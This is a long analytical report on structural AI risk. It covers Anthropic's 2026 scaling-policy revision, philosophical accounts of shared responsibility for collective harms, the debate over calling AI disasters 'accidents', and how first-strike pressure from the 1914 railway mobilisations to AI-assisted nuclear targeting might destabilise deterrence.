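Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The old policy aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other developers did. But the risk to society depends on all developers. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

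Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim that one actor's restraint would leave the risk about the same, while Anthropic claims that it could increase the risk. In the hiking example, that means the remaining two become more than 14.6% likely to start an avalanche, or that the hiker who stays home was the guide who kept the others on the safer path. The second possibility requires Anthropic to be safer than its rivals and to make them safer by competing with them. That may be true, but other developers could easily believe the same about themselves, and they can't all be safer than their rivals.

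Anthropic conceded that the situation it described had "not yet arisen". It had not paused and been overtaken, so its argument was a forecast. Its experience up to then had been better than the forecast. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons alone and, according to its announcement of the new policy (Anthropic, 2026), at a reasonable cost.

Its main worry was about later stages. It cited a RAND report, which judged that the strongest level of protection against model theft was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. This reason differs from the first. A company may be unable to meet a standard alone whatever its competitors do, but whether it sees any point in meeting the standard alone depends on them.

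Anthropic also gave two reasons that have little to do with competitors' conduct. Its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's new policy sets out what it will do in three situations:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
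- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The second promise suits a stag hunt, but it is fragile because it applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful. One careless rival, or one that Anthropic cannot assess, releases Anthropic from the promise, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If every developer adopted the same appendix, a careful industry would stay careful because each developer would be bound to keep up with the rest, but an industry in which none were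 careful could carry on unchanged without anyone breaking the promise.

In the race models, one firm's commitment can slow its rivals only if they believe it. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, and the company need not publish the new version until the day it takes effect. It issued three further versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes so fast, but it makes the policy a poor guide to what the company will do in a year.

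### When one company led and others followed

Some evidence suggests that one company's safety policy can change what others do. Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top" in which competitors adopted similar ones. It reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first announcement, and that some companies later used filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then began to require the leading developers to publish such frameworks. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for those rules.

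Anthropic is judging its own influence here, and the order of events doesn't prove causation. Other developers faced the same public worries and might have written such policies anyway. But if even part of the account is right, one company's voluntary step in 2023 helped create legal duties for its competitors and so changed everyone's incentives. The counterfactual claim is fairly reliable when it concerns an actor's own share of the risk, but much less so when, as in this case, the actor can change what others do.

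The practices that spread were fairly easy to adopt, though. A developer can publish a framework and filter dangerous requests without falling behind its competitors. A long pause might make it fall behind, and Anthropic's record up to February 2026 doesn't show how competitors would have reacted to one.

### "Others would do it anyway"

A company can sincerely believe that restraint is pointless and still have a financial interest in believing it. The claim is hard to refute, because once the company has gone ahead, nobody can observe what its rivals would have done if it had stopped.

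The excuse can also become true because people act on it. If all twenty hikers go, the risk is 87.8%, and each can correctly say that staying at home would cut it by only 1.4 points. If none of them goes, the risk is zero. Their individual effects add up to just 27 points, so their separate calculations leave out about 61 points of the risk. With three hikers, the total risk is 27%, and the individual effects add up to 24 points of it, so the excuse is much weaker.

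Companies make their reasoning public, which gives rivals a reason to copy it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. A rival that hears this learns that neither plans to go first, but also that two of the few companies that matter might accept a limit that applied to everyone.

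A company's support for such a limit is some evidence that it means the argument. A developer that kept going only because its competitors would not stop should welcome a rule that bound them all, while one that was using its competitors as an excuse would find fault with each proposal. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems, and whether their arguments are good enough. The recommendation puts little constraint on Anthropic until a regulator adopts it. A better test would be whether a company supports a specific rule that would delay one of its own models.

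## Who is responsible when many people contribute to a harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe claimed in 2019 that AI could do harm without an accident or obvious misuse, but they did not claim that nobody would be to blame. In 2025, Shah and colleagues seemed to make that further claim in a diagram that describes structural risks as harms from multi-agent dynamics "where no single agent is at fault".

Elsewhere in the same paper they define structural risks by whether one change would have prevented the harm, the test that the previous section examined. They also describe them as harms that no human or AI intends, with causes slow enough to leave people plenty of time, in principle, to counteract them. These are three different claims. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message didn't want to hurt anyone, and the car worked perfectly, but the driver is still at fault. So a harm can involve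 no misuse and no malfunction and still be someone's fault. Having plenty of time even strengthens the case for fault, since it is easier to blame someone who had ten years to prevent a harm than someone who had a second.

The phrase in the diagram is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody is at fault, or only that no single agent bears all the fault. The second reading is much easier to defend, and it leaves open how much blame each agent deserves.

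### Contributing, foreseeing and having a choice

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and did so willingly, which roughly means without ignorance or compulsion. Officials can therefore offer the excuse that they did not cause the outcome or that they did not act willingly.

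In *Voids or Fragmentation*, the philosophers Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, their conduct was one of its causes, and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. Likelihood here means what the person had good reason to believe was likely, so responsibility depends partly on what they could foresee.

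Braham and van Hees count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. A contributor can therefore be a cause of a harm that would have happened without it. Suppose five factories on a river each dump a tonne of waste a year, and three tonnes are enough to kill the fish. Each factory can truthfully say that the fish would have died without its tonne. But its tonne and the tonnes of any two other factories are together enough to kill the fish, and those two tonnes alone are not, so all five factories are causes. Each could also have kept its waste out of the river, so all five are responsible for the dead fish.

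This means an actor may be unable to prevent a harm and still be at fault for it, so two claims that Shah and colleagues make do not follow from each other. If one of the twenty hikers in the previous section stays home, the total risk hardly changes, but her own chance of starting an avalanche falls from 10% to zero.

Each condition can still fail when many people act, and the first, causation, is especially hard to establish for structural harms. A factory's waste kills fish directly, but a company that comes second in an AI race may contribute to harm only by frightening the winner into cutting its testing. The winner still makes that decision freely, and courts often treat a free decision as breaking the chain of causation. Counting everyone who adds to competitive pressure as a cause would make almost every firm in an industry a cause of what the worst one does, while counting none of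 them would leave nobody responsible for the pressure.

Some harms come from a combination that nobody could have expected. Two trading programs may each behave sensibly in every test and start a crash only when they interact. Their owners have a good excuse the first time, but not after a well-known crash or a published warning.

In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, a bank teller could have stopped a robbery only by risking their life, so the condition about alternatives isn't met. Companies often claim to be in the same position, and sometimes they may be. In the earlier layoffs example, a firm that keeps a worker gives up $40 a day. That could ruin a small firm with thin margins, but a rich one could absorb the loss. The same incentive can therefore excuse one competitor and not another.

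### Outcomes that belong to nobody

A responsibility void, as Braham and van Hees use the term, is an outcome for which no individual is responsible. In their simplest example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they choose different ones. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither could have made it less likely by choosing the other place.

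Coordination failures can have serious results. The economist Samuel Bowles describes a case from an Indian village that has the form of a stag hunt, and he considers it one of the sources of poverty. The farmers would all harvest more if they all planted earlier, but birds would eat the seed of anyone who planted early alone. A farmer who waits is hardly to blame, since planting early alone would lose them a crop and help nobody. Structural harms with no one at fault are most likely to take this form. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, an actor who shows restraint usually spares somebody else some harm, so an actor who shows none can be excused only by what they would lose through restraint.

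Committees seem to offer another way for responsibility to disappear. Suppose that a company's rules allow it to release a model only if it is safe, legal and profitable, and that three directors vote on each question separately:

| Director | Is it safe? | Is it legal? | Will it pay? | Wants to release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes | No |
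| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rules say yes |

The model is released even though every director opposes releasing it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that in cases like this no member is responsible, though the group may be. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, thought philosophers had been too quick to draw such conclusions. The first director could have stopped the release by voting "no" on safety, despite believing the model safe. The directors are free of responsibility only if it would be wrong to vote against their honest opinions. On a safety board it arguably would be, since the board exists to collect honest opinions. But then responsibility may fall on whoever wrote a voting rule that can release a model against everyone's judgment, since they could have added a final vote on the release itself.

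Another kind of responsibility void arises when everyone justifiably but wrongly rules out what then happens. Braham and van Hees think this requires rather peculiar circumstances in a committee, but concede that they can't say the same of people interacting outside committees.

According to one theorem, no procedure for turning several people's choices into an outcome can guarantee both that every feature of the outcome has someone responsible for it and that everyone responsible for any feature is responsible for the same ones, unless one person can dictate the outcome. Suppose a committee is choosing between Ben and Alice, both social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is tied, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Only the chair is responsible both for the hire being a theorist and for the hire being a man. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility only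 for the first, and the member who voted for Charlie only for the second.

Braham and van Hees conclude that we should design institutions to exclude voids and put up with this fragmentation. They add that the theorem shows only that some possible course of events produces a void or a fragmented result, and that their proof may count features of an outcome that nobody cares about. They also leave out the possibility that a company itself is responsible. Even so, the theorem implies that fragmented responsibility is a normal result of joint action, and it is easy to mistake for a void. An investigator who looks for one person responsible for the whole harm may find nobody and wrongly conclude that nobody was responsible for any of it.

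### Many makers and unpredictable machines

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all played some part. Nissenbaum saw three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

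A. Feder Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues returned to these barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) and argued that machine learning makes them all harder to overcome. A single product may now depend on one group's data, another's pretrained model and a third's programming tools. Developers can also present a harmful mistake as an unavoidable statistical error. When responsibility is spread across so many people, the person closest to the harm is the easiest to accuse. After the Uber crash, for example, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

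The responsibility gap that Andreas Matthias described in 2004 has a different cause. He argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict what it will do once it has learned from its surroundings, so they lack the control that would make it fair to blame them. Such a gap can arise with one maker, one machine and one victim. The structural cases in the 2019 article need several actors, but can arise even when the machines are predictable. Better methods for understanding AI systems would narrow Matthias's gap but do little about a race.

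The two problems can combine when competition leads a company to release a system whose behavior it can't predict. Its managers may be unable to foresee the particular failure, but they know the system is unpredictable, and they can be held responsible for releasing it.

Philosophers now also use "responsibility gap" for cases where people bear some responsibility for a harm, but too little to account for all of it. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) mentions the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska as a possible example. Some individuals were responsible for the tanker's crash, but on the leading theories their combined responsibility doesn't seem large enough for the damage. Most structural harms may be more like this than like cases where no one is responsible, because several people each do something a little wrong and the harm is out of proportion to any of those wrongs.

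### Sandy's apartment

Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, developed the best-known theory of responsibility for such harms. Her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) includes a story about Sandy, a single mother of two who has to move because a developer is converting her building. Flats near her job in a suburban mall cost too much, so she spends her savings on a car to be able to live farther out. She finds a flat she can afford, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. She no longer has the money, and she and her children may become homeless.

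Everyone Sandy deals with obeys the law, and most are polite to her. Young argues that Sandy still suffers an injustice, caused by the combined effect of ordinary decisions by landlords, developers, planners, employers and home buyers. Young calls this structural injustice and distinguishes it from the wrongs of individuals and the deliberate policies of oppressive states.

Young separates two kinds of responsibility. Courts use the liability model, which assigns responsibility to those who wrongfully caused a past harm and, by doing so, usually absolves everyone else. It suits cases such as a landlord illegally evicting a tenant. Her social connection model covers everyone whose actions help to sustain the unjust process. They do not deserve blame for Sandy's situation, but they share a responsibility to change the process, which they can do only by acting together. How much each should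 do depends on their power to change the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act.

This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe want from policy, which is collective action without a search for culprits. Young's account also covers outcomes that are not worse for everyone, which the game in an earlier section could not. Landlords and homeowners, for example, may gain from the system that hurts Sandy.

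In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objected to Young's attempt to separate forward-looking responsibility from blame. She argued that if people have a responsibility to change an unjust process and do nothing for years, they have failed in a duty, and it is natural to blame them.

The political theorist Maeve McKeown makes a related criticism in *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024). She thinks Young's account fits only "pure" structural injustice, which nobody intends and nobody has the power to end. Some structural injustice is avoidable, because powerful actors could change the process that produces it but don't. Some is deliberate, because powerful actors keep the process going for their own benefit. McKeown holds that they are to blame in both cases.

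The same mechanism can produce harm in any of her three categories. In the layoffs model, many small firms replace their workers and together destroy their own market. The harm is pure if no government can act. It is avoidable if a government could impose the tax that works in the model but doesn't because it fears giving offense. It is at least partly deliberate if a company that sells the automation software lobbies against the tax. The firms' incentives are the same in all three cases, so knowing that incentives caused a harm doesn't settle who is to blame for it.

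If Carl Shulman was right that a handful of governments could slow an AI race, McKeown would call the harm from that race avoidable. It is therefore important to find out how much power those governments have, but calling the harm structural can discourage people from asking.

### Krueger's objection to "accident"

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, accepts the idea of structural risk but rejects the conclusion that nobody is to blame. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent) is structural, "like climate change". He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently, without accounting for the harm to others, as he thinks they do with any unregulated technology of this sort.

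Krueger objected to "accident" because it makes a disaster sound unforeseeable, when he thought the developers should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He objected to "misuse" because it suggests a villain who wants the disaster. He wrote that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He did not accept good intentions, or a failure to predict exactly how things went wrong, as an excuse.

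Rohin Shah, later first author on the Google DeepMind paper, replied that when a company has deployed a product, these words have the opposite connotations for him. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggests that the problem lay in the structure and that no particular person or organisation was at fault. The 2025 diagram uses "structural" in this sense.

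Krueger admitted this was a good point. He still thought "structural" was more accurate, but could see a rhetorical case against it. He worried that "accident" leads people to think developers just need to take more care, when incentives will push them to take less.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, did not see why calling a harm an "accident" should excuse anyone. Americans speak of the Three Mile Island accident, yet the presidential commission that investigated it assigned plenty of blame. He wanted a word for cases where an AI system kills everyone although the people who switched it on never wanted that, because newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI catastrophe is about villains. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident.

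Byrnes nevertheless agreed that "accident" and "misuse" do not cover everything. He imagined two countries at war, each with an AI system that faithfully tries to win, and the two systems together kill everyone. Neither system did anything its designers had not wanted, and neither country had to be a bad actor. Byrnes thought it was clear whether designers intended a result in most cases that worried him, while Krueger thought it would often be unclear because people's intentions are incomplete. They mainly disagreed about which disasters are most likely.

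Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, pointed out a practical problem with calling the danger "recklessness". Researchers who don't feel reckless will decide that the warning is about somebody else.

There is also a philosophical dispute about whether negligence deserves blame. Greenberg's *What does it say about me* lists several legal scholars who question blame for negligence, mostly as a ground for criminal punishment. They argue that a negligent person never noticed the risk and so never chose to run it. Krueger's case depends only partly on this dispute, because he believes some developers did know better. If so, their fault is more serious than negligence.

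### From intent to accident

A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggested borrowing the law's categories, which run from intent through oblique intent, recklessness and negligence to accident. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains the first four to ask when a machine could meet them, but they are easier to apply to people. He draws on English law and the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have adapted.

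An invented case shows how the levels work when several companies compete. Four companies sell health insurers an AI system that answers calls from patients. It estimates each caller's chance of having a dangerous condition and sends an ambulance if the chance is above 0.5%. The insurers don't want to pay for needless trips, so they give contracts to whichever company sends the fewest ambulances. One company raises its threshold to 1%, and the others soon follow. The software estimates the risks accurately and does what its designers intended.

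Suppose each company takes a million calls a year, and 10,000 of them fall between the two thresholds, with an average risk of 0.75%. Then 75 of those callers have a dangerous condition. If waiting at home kills one in five of them, each company's change causes 15 deaths a year. A company that went back to 0.5% alone would lose its contracts to rivals that use 1%, so the same callers would die. All four companies would accept a rule that held everyone to 0.5%, because contracts depend only on how they compare with one another.

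The case passes the four tests for structural risk fairly easily. The companies' degree of fault depends on what their managers had in mind:

| Level | Legal test | A company at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Causing the result is the person's aim, or a means to it | Wants expensive patients to die |
| Oblique intent, or knowledge | The person knows that the result is practically certain to follow | Has calculated the 15 deaths |
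| Recklessness | The person consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Knows that some callers will suffer but hasn't asked how many |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of the risk but ought to have been aware | Copies a rival's threshold without a thought |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected the person to know | Tested the threshold properly, but a new disease has misleading early symptoms |

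No company meets the test for direct intent. The insurers save money on ambulances whether or not the callers live, so the deaths are neither the aim nor the means. Some legal rules cover only direct intent. Ashton cites *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which the United States Supreme Court held that a law with a racially discriminatory effect was unconstitutional only if its makers had intended to discriminate. Such a rule will not cover most structural harm.

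Oblique intent is harder to rule out. Ashton gives the example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers dead, but he knows that they will almost certainly die. Similarly, the company knows that its new threshold will almost certainly kill some of its callers. The risk to each caller averages 15 in a million, but the chance that the threshold kills nobody in a year is less than one in a million. Ashton notes that automation generally has this effect, because repeating a tiny risk often enough makes a bad outcome likely.

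But a carmaker also knows that some people will die in its cars, and few would call it a murderer. Any threshold above zero will lead to some deaths, and a health ministry might choose 1% for a good reason, such as keeping ambulances free for heart attacks. The company's motive counts against it, because it accepted the deaths to keep a contract.

Never doing the calculation may not protect a company. Ashton notes that courts sometimes treat deliberate blindness to a fact as knowledge of it. Even where they don't, the company may still be reckless. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness depends on how a law-abiding person would behave "in the actor's situation", and the companies' lawyers would argue that this situation includes three competitors with a threshold of 1%. If a court accepted that, companies could use the competition that caused the harm as a defense, and the defense would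 get stronger as more companies adopted the threshold.

American negligence law has an old answer to this. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, an appeals court considered barges that had sunk in a storm while being towed by tugs with no working radios to receive weather warnings. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can fall behind what reasonable care requires. On that principle, a company that copied the 1% threshold could not defend itself by showing that everybody used it.

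At the bottom of the scale, where a new disease misleads a careful company, nobody is at fault. A legislature could still make the company pay through strict liability, which requires proof of harm but not of fault. That would also change incentives, because every company would have to count the deaths as a cost when choosing its threshold.

The insurers and the health regulator are each partly responsible, though neither answered any calls. The insurers designed a contest that rewards companies for sending fewer ambulances, and the regulator set no upper limit on the threshold for sending one. If one company were convicted, its replacement would face the same contest and still have no limit. Suppose a coroner notices the deaths and publishes a report. Before the report, the regulator was perhaps negligent. If it reads the report and still sets no limit, it is at least reckless, and so is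 any insurer that signs next year's contract on the same terms.

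## First-strike pressure, from the railways of 1914 to nuclear forces

The 2019 article opens with the example of Europe's railways in 1914, and its leading AI example is nuclear deterrence. In both cases, a technology is thought to reward whoever moves first, so even a government that would rather wait has a reason to hurry.

### War by timetable

In 1914 the armies of continental Europe relied on reservists to reach full strength. To go to war, a government had to call them up, equip them at depots and carry the units to stations near the frontier, which only railways could do quickly. Ham's *War by train timetable* cites the historian David Stevenson's figures of 10,000 trains for the French mobilisation and 1,000 for the British.

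Staff officers planned these movements years ahead. A line can carry only so many trains a day, and the wagons that take one regiment to the frontier have to come back for the next. A government that sent part of its army to one border used wagons, crews and track that the plan for the whole army needed. Planners therefore warned that a partial mobilisation would wreck a full one, so governments seemed to have to choose between mobilising the whole army and mobilising none of it.

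The pressure to start early came from the fear that the enemy's trains would arrive first. Germany had the most reason to worry. Its general staff expected to fight France and Russia together, and planned to beat France in about six weeks while Russia, which had longer distances to cover and fewer railway lines, was still assembling its army. Each day that Russia mobilised before Germany left less time to beat France. The plan also called for an attack on the Belgian railway junction at Liège within days, so for Germany mobilising and going to war were almost the same act. French and Russian troops could, in principle, mobilise and then wait behind their own borders.

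The British historian A. J. P. Taylor used these facts to explain the war in *War by Time-Table* (1969). In his view, the governments used mobilisation as a threat and then could not take it back. According to the summary of his argument in The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, stopping a plan in motion would unravel the whole process, and the lost opportunity might not come again.

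### What historians object

The American historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that the leaders had not lost control. In an article on the meaning of mobilisation, published in the winter of 1990–91, he argued that ministers in St Petersburg and Berlin knew that if Russia called up its whole army, Germany would do the same, and that German mobilisation meant war. In his account, the Russian government went ahead on 30 July largely because it had concluded that war was coming anyway. If Trachtenberg is right, the timetables affected when the leaders had to decide, but the leaders accepted war knowingly.

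Some events of that week also suggest that the trains were easier to stop than Taylor thought. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation, cancelled it the same evening after a telegram from the German emperor, and ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary instead. The next day his ministers and generals persuaded him to return to general mobilisation. On 1 August the emperor, who briefly hoped that France would stay neutral, asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke told him it was impossible. After the war Hermann von Staabs, a general who had run the army's railway planning, published a book arguing that four of the seven armies in the west could have gone east by the middle of August. Staabs was defending his old department, but Moltke was not neutral either.

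The railways also existed during earlier crises. The moderator of *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), a discussion among historians, remarked that governments had managed previous Balkan crises without a general war. Something besides timetables must have been different in 1914. The National Archives suggests that the alliances that set the powers against one another might be to blame, with the railways as a catalyst.

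The political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1984) raises a difficulty for the mechanism itself by listing railways among the inventions that helped defenders. Jervis's point that governments before 1914 wrongly thought attack had the advantage would then apply to railways too. A defender could rush reserves by rail to wherever the line was weakest, while an attacker who had advanced past the end of his own railway had to walk. On this view, railways rewarded waiting, and governments hurried because they had misjudged them.

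### What survives of the railway example

Railways may have done more harm in the years before the crisis than in its last week. In *The Great Train Race*, a study of French and German railways, Mitchell (1992) judges that they did not lead directly to war but sped up the competition between the powers. Stevenson (1999) turns Taylor's phrase into a question in *War by timetable?*, which examines the railway race before 1914. By 1914, French loans were paying for new Russian lines toward the German border. German generals expected that within a few years Russia would mobilise too fast for their plan to work, and Moltke thought that if war had to come, it should come soon.

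This pressure differs from the one Taylor described. A government acts pre-emptively when it attacks because it expects to be attacked within days, and preventively when it attacks because it expects its rival to be stronger in three years. It may attack preventively even if moving first brings no particular advantage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's phrase "speedy and all-or-nothing mobilization decisions" covers only the pre-emptive kind. There is probably better evidence for the preventive kind.

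The example only partly passes the four tests. Railways did change what governments had reason to do, though partly because of mistaken beliefs about the advantages of attacking. The trains worked as designed, but it is doubtful that the harm was unintended. Nobody planned four years of slaughter, yet Austria-Hungary wanted a war with Serbia, and some German leaders were willing to risk one with Russia and France.

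The 1914 case fits the structural view least well on the test about a single actor. If Germany had refused to support Austria-Hungary in July, there would probably have been no general war that summer, regardless of the railway timetables. A defender of the structural view can reply that the next crisis would have brought the same temptations, but that is a claim about the level of risk and is much harder to check. On the last test, the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian empires had collapsed by the end of 1918. Their rulers would surely have preferred the peace of June 1914, but in July 1914 some of them expected to do better by fighting.

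### Why a surprise nuclear attack does not pay

In an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the policy researcher Nikita Lalwani says that a first strike against a state with a second-strike capability is suicidal. That capability depends on how many weapons would survive an attack and whether anyone could still give the order to fire them.

Missiles in concrete silos are hard to destroy but easy to find, and warheads have become accurate enough to threaten them. The nuclear powers responded by putting missiles on submarines and trucks, which survive because an attacker does not know where they are. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* adds that an attacker lacks missiles fast and precise enough to destroy the silos before the missiles inside can launch.

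A state that wanted to escape retaliation could destroy its rival's weapons on the ground and at sea, cut the rival's leaders off from those weapons, or shoot down any that were launched. AI might help with all three, and most of the debate is about finding hidden weapons.

### A launcher that keeps moving

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND made the argument that Zwetsloot and Dafoe repeated a year later. In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops for nuclear specialists and AI researchers on what might happen by 2040. The participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could seriously weaken nuclear stability, but they didn't agree on how.

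Geist and Lohn's most important claim is that a tracking system can be dangerous without working. They suggest that a system that nearly works might be worse than one that does, because it is good enough to frighten the other side but too poor for anyone to know what would happen if its owner relied on it. Similarly, in the crisis game earlier in this report, the payoff from striking first affects the decision only through each government's estimate of it.

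A RAND model of an attack on a missile truck illustrates this. Even if the attacker knows exactly where the truck is at launch, the truck keeps driving while the missile is in the air, so the attacker has to destroy every place it could have reached. According to the model, that takes three 475-kiloton warheads from a submarine-launched missile with a flight time of ten minutes, or five 100-kiloton ones. Attacking a hundred trucks would take 300 of the larger warheads.

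Shorter flight times solve this problem, but better image recognition does not. A truck that can be anywhere within five kilometres after ten minutes can only be within two and a half kilometres after five, a quarter of the area. Updating the target's position while the missile is in the air has a similar effect. In the model, one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by would be enough, and even conventional weapons might be enough from a few minutes away. Geist and Lohn find conventional weapons especially worrying because a threat to use them is much easier to believe.

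An attacker would therefore have to station forces near the launchers and would have only minutes to use them. A state that saw such forces gathering around its borders might well conclude that it must use its missiles or lose them. But the same finding suggests a remedy. States could agree to keep such weapons at least a certain distance from each other's launchers, and could check that the others complied.

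### Hiding, decoys and sheer numbers

Participants in the second workshop disagreed about whether AI could find the launchers. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought that it could. Another group included an expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot detect. That group thought that the side hiding its launchers would always be able to fool the other side's software. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a recognition system misidentify what it shows. The participants who knew most about AI were thus more sceptical about this use of it, though one workshop is a small sample.

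Optimism about detection has grown since. *AI and ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that outside researchers have analysed North Korean missile bases using little more than commercial satellite photographs. It also reports an argument that a moderately large group of radar satellites, which can see through cloud and at night, could almost continuously watch most areas where mobile missiles are likely to be. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could let a state find submarines as well as truck-mounted missiles, guide its own missiles more precisely and defend itself against the few enemy missiles that survived.

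*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, another forum post, replies that an attacker would have to find and destroy silos, mobile launchers, bombers and submarines all at the same time. It concludes that a large technological lead might make this possible but would not make it certain enough to justify the risk. Some arithmetic shows how demanding "certain enough" is. If an attack has the same independent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that none survives is:

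| Chance of destroying each launcher | None of 100 survives | None of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | About 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 36.6% | 4.9% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 74.1% |

Building more launchers therefore protects a state even against an excellent detector. Decoys also help. If each of the hundred trucks in the RAND example had four dummies that the attacker could not distinguish from the real truck, the attack would take 1,500 warheads instead of 300. That is nearly all of the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces, allowed each side.

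The table can overstate either side's chances because real failures are correlated. A trick that hides one truck may hide them all, and a breakthrough that exposes one may expose them all. An attacker might also accept less than complete success. At 95%, an average of five launchers out of a hundred survive, and a missile defence that stopped four fifths of their missiles would let through about one launcher's worth. Few governments would accept even that, but one that believed war was certain might compare it with being hit by missiles from all hundred.

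These sources are arguments about what a very capable future AI could do. None of them measures whether detection is improving faster than concealment, and no state has publicly shown that it can track a rival's whole submarine fleet.

### Command posts and minutes

An attacker might find it easier to kill the people who can order retaliation than to find every missile. Soviet leaders worried about this late in the Cold War, and considered a system that would launch the surviving missiles automatically if it lost contact with the leadership. Geist and Lohn report that the Soviets seem to have rejected this system in favour of Perimetr, which would pass the authority to launch to officers in the field, so that a launch would still depend on a person. A threat to command can thus lead a state to delegate or automate the authority to launch, which makes an accidental launch more likely.

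By then, the United States had explored its own use of early AI. The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, a research project of the late 1980s, aimed to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to hunt Soviet mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn describe it as one of a set of planned systems that would have severely threatened the Soviet arsenal if the United States had built them all.

Conventional weapons that use AI to find or choose targets could also hit command posts, by design or by mistake. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that such an attack on nuclear infrastructure could provoke a nuclear response, and says that India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, and the fighting ended within days.

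AI could give leaders more or less time to decide. Better early-warning systems would give them more minutes and fewer false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet system reported an American attack that did not exist, and Geist and Lohn think more reliable sensors could make such mistakes rarer. But the Irregular Warfare Center notes that Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons shorten the time between detecting a launch and having to respond, which they would do even without AI. Leaders may then rely on software to save time, and the Arms Control Association warns that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even when it is confidently wrong.

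### What states have done since 2019

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey of open evidence for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found signs of AI in Chinese radars, early-warning platforms, satellites and missile guidance, and in American maintenance, planning, diagnostics and testing. India's official documents cover AI for border surveillance at length but contain very little about its nuclear forces. Many of the survey's sources are technical papers, press reports and industry claims, so it is better evidence of where states are probably using AI than of how well it works. It presents no evidence that one state can now find another's hidden missiles.

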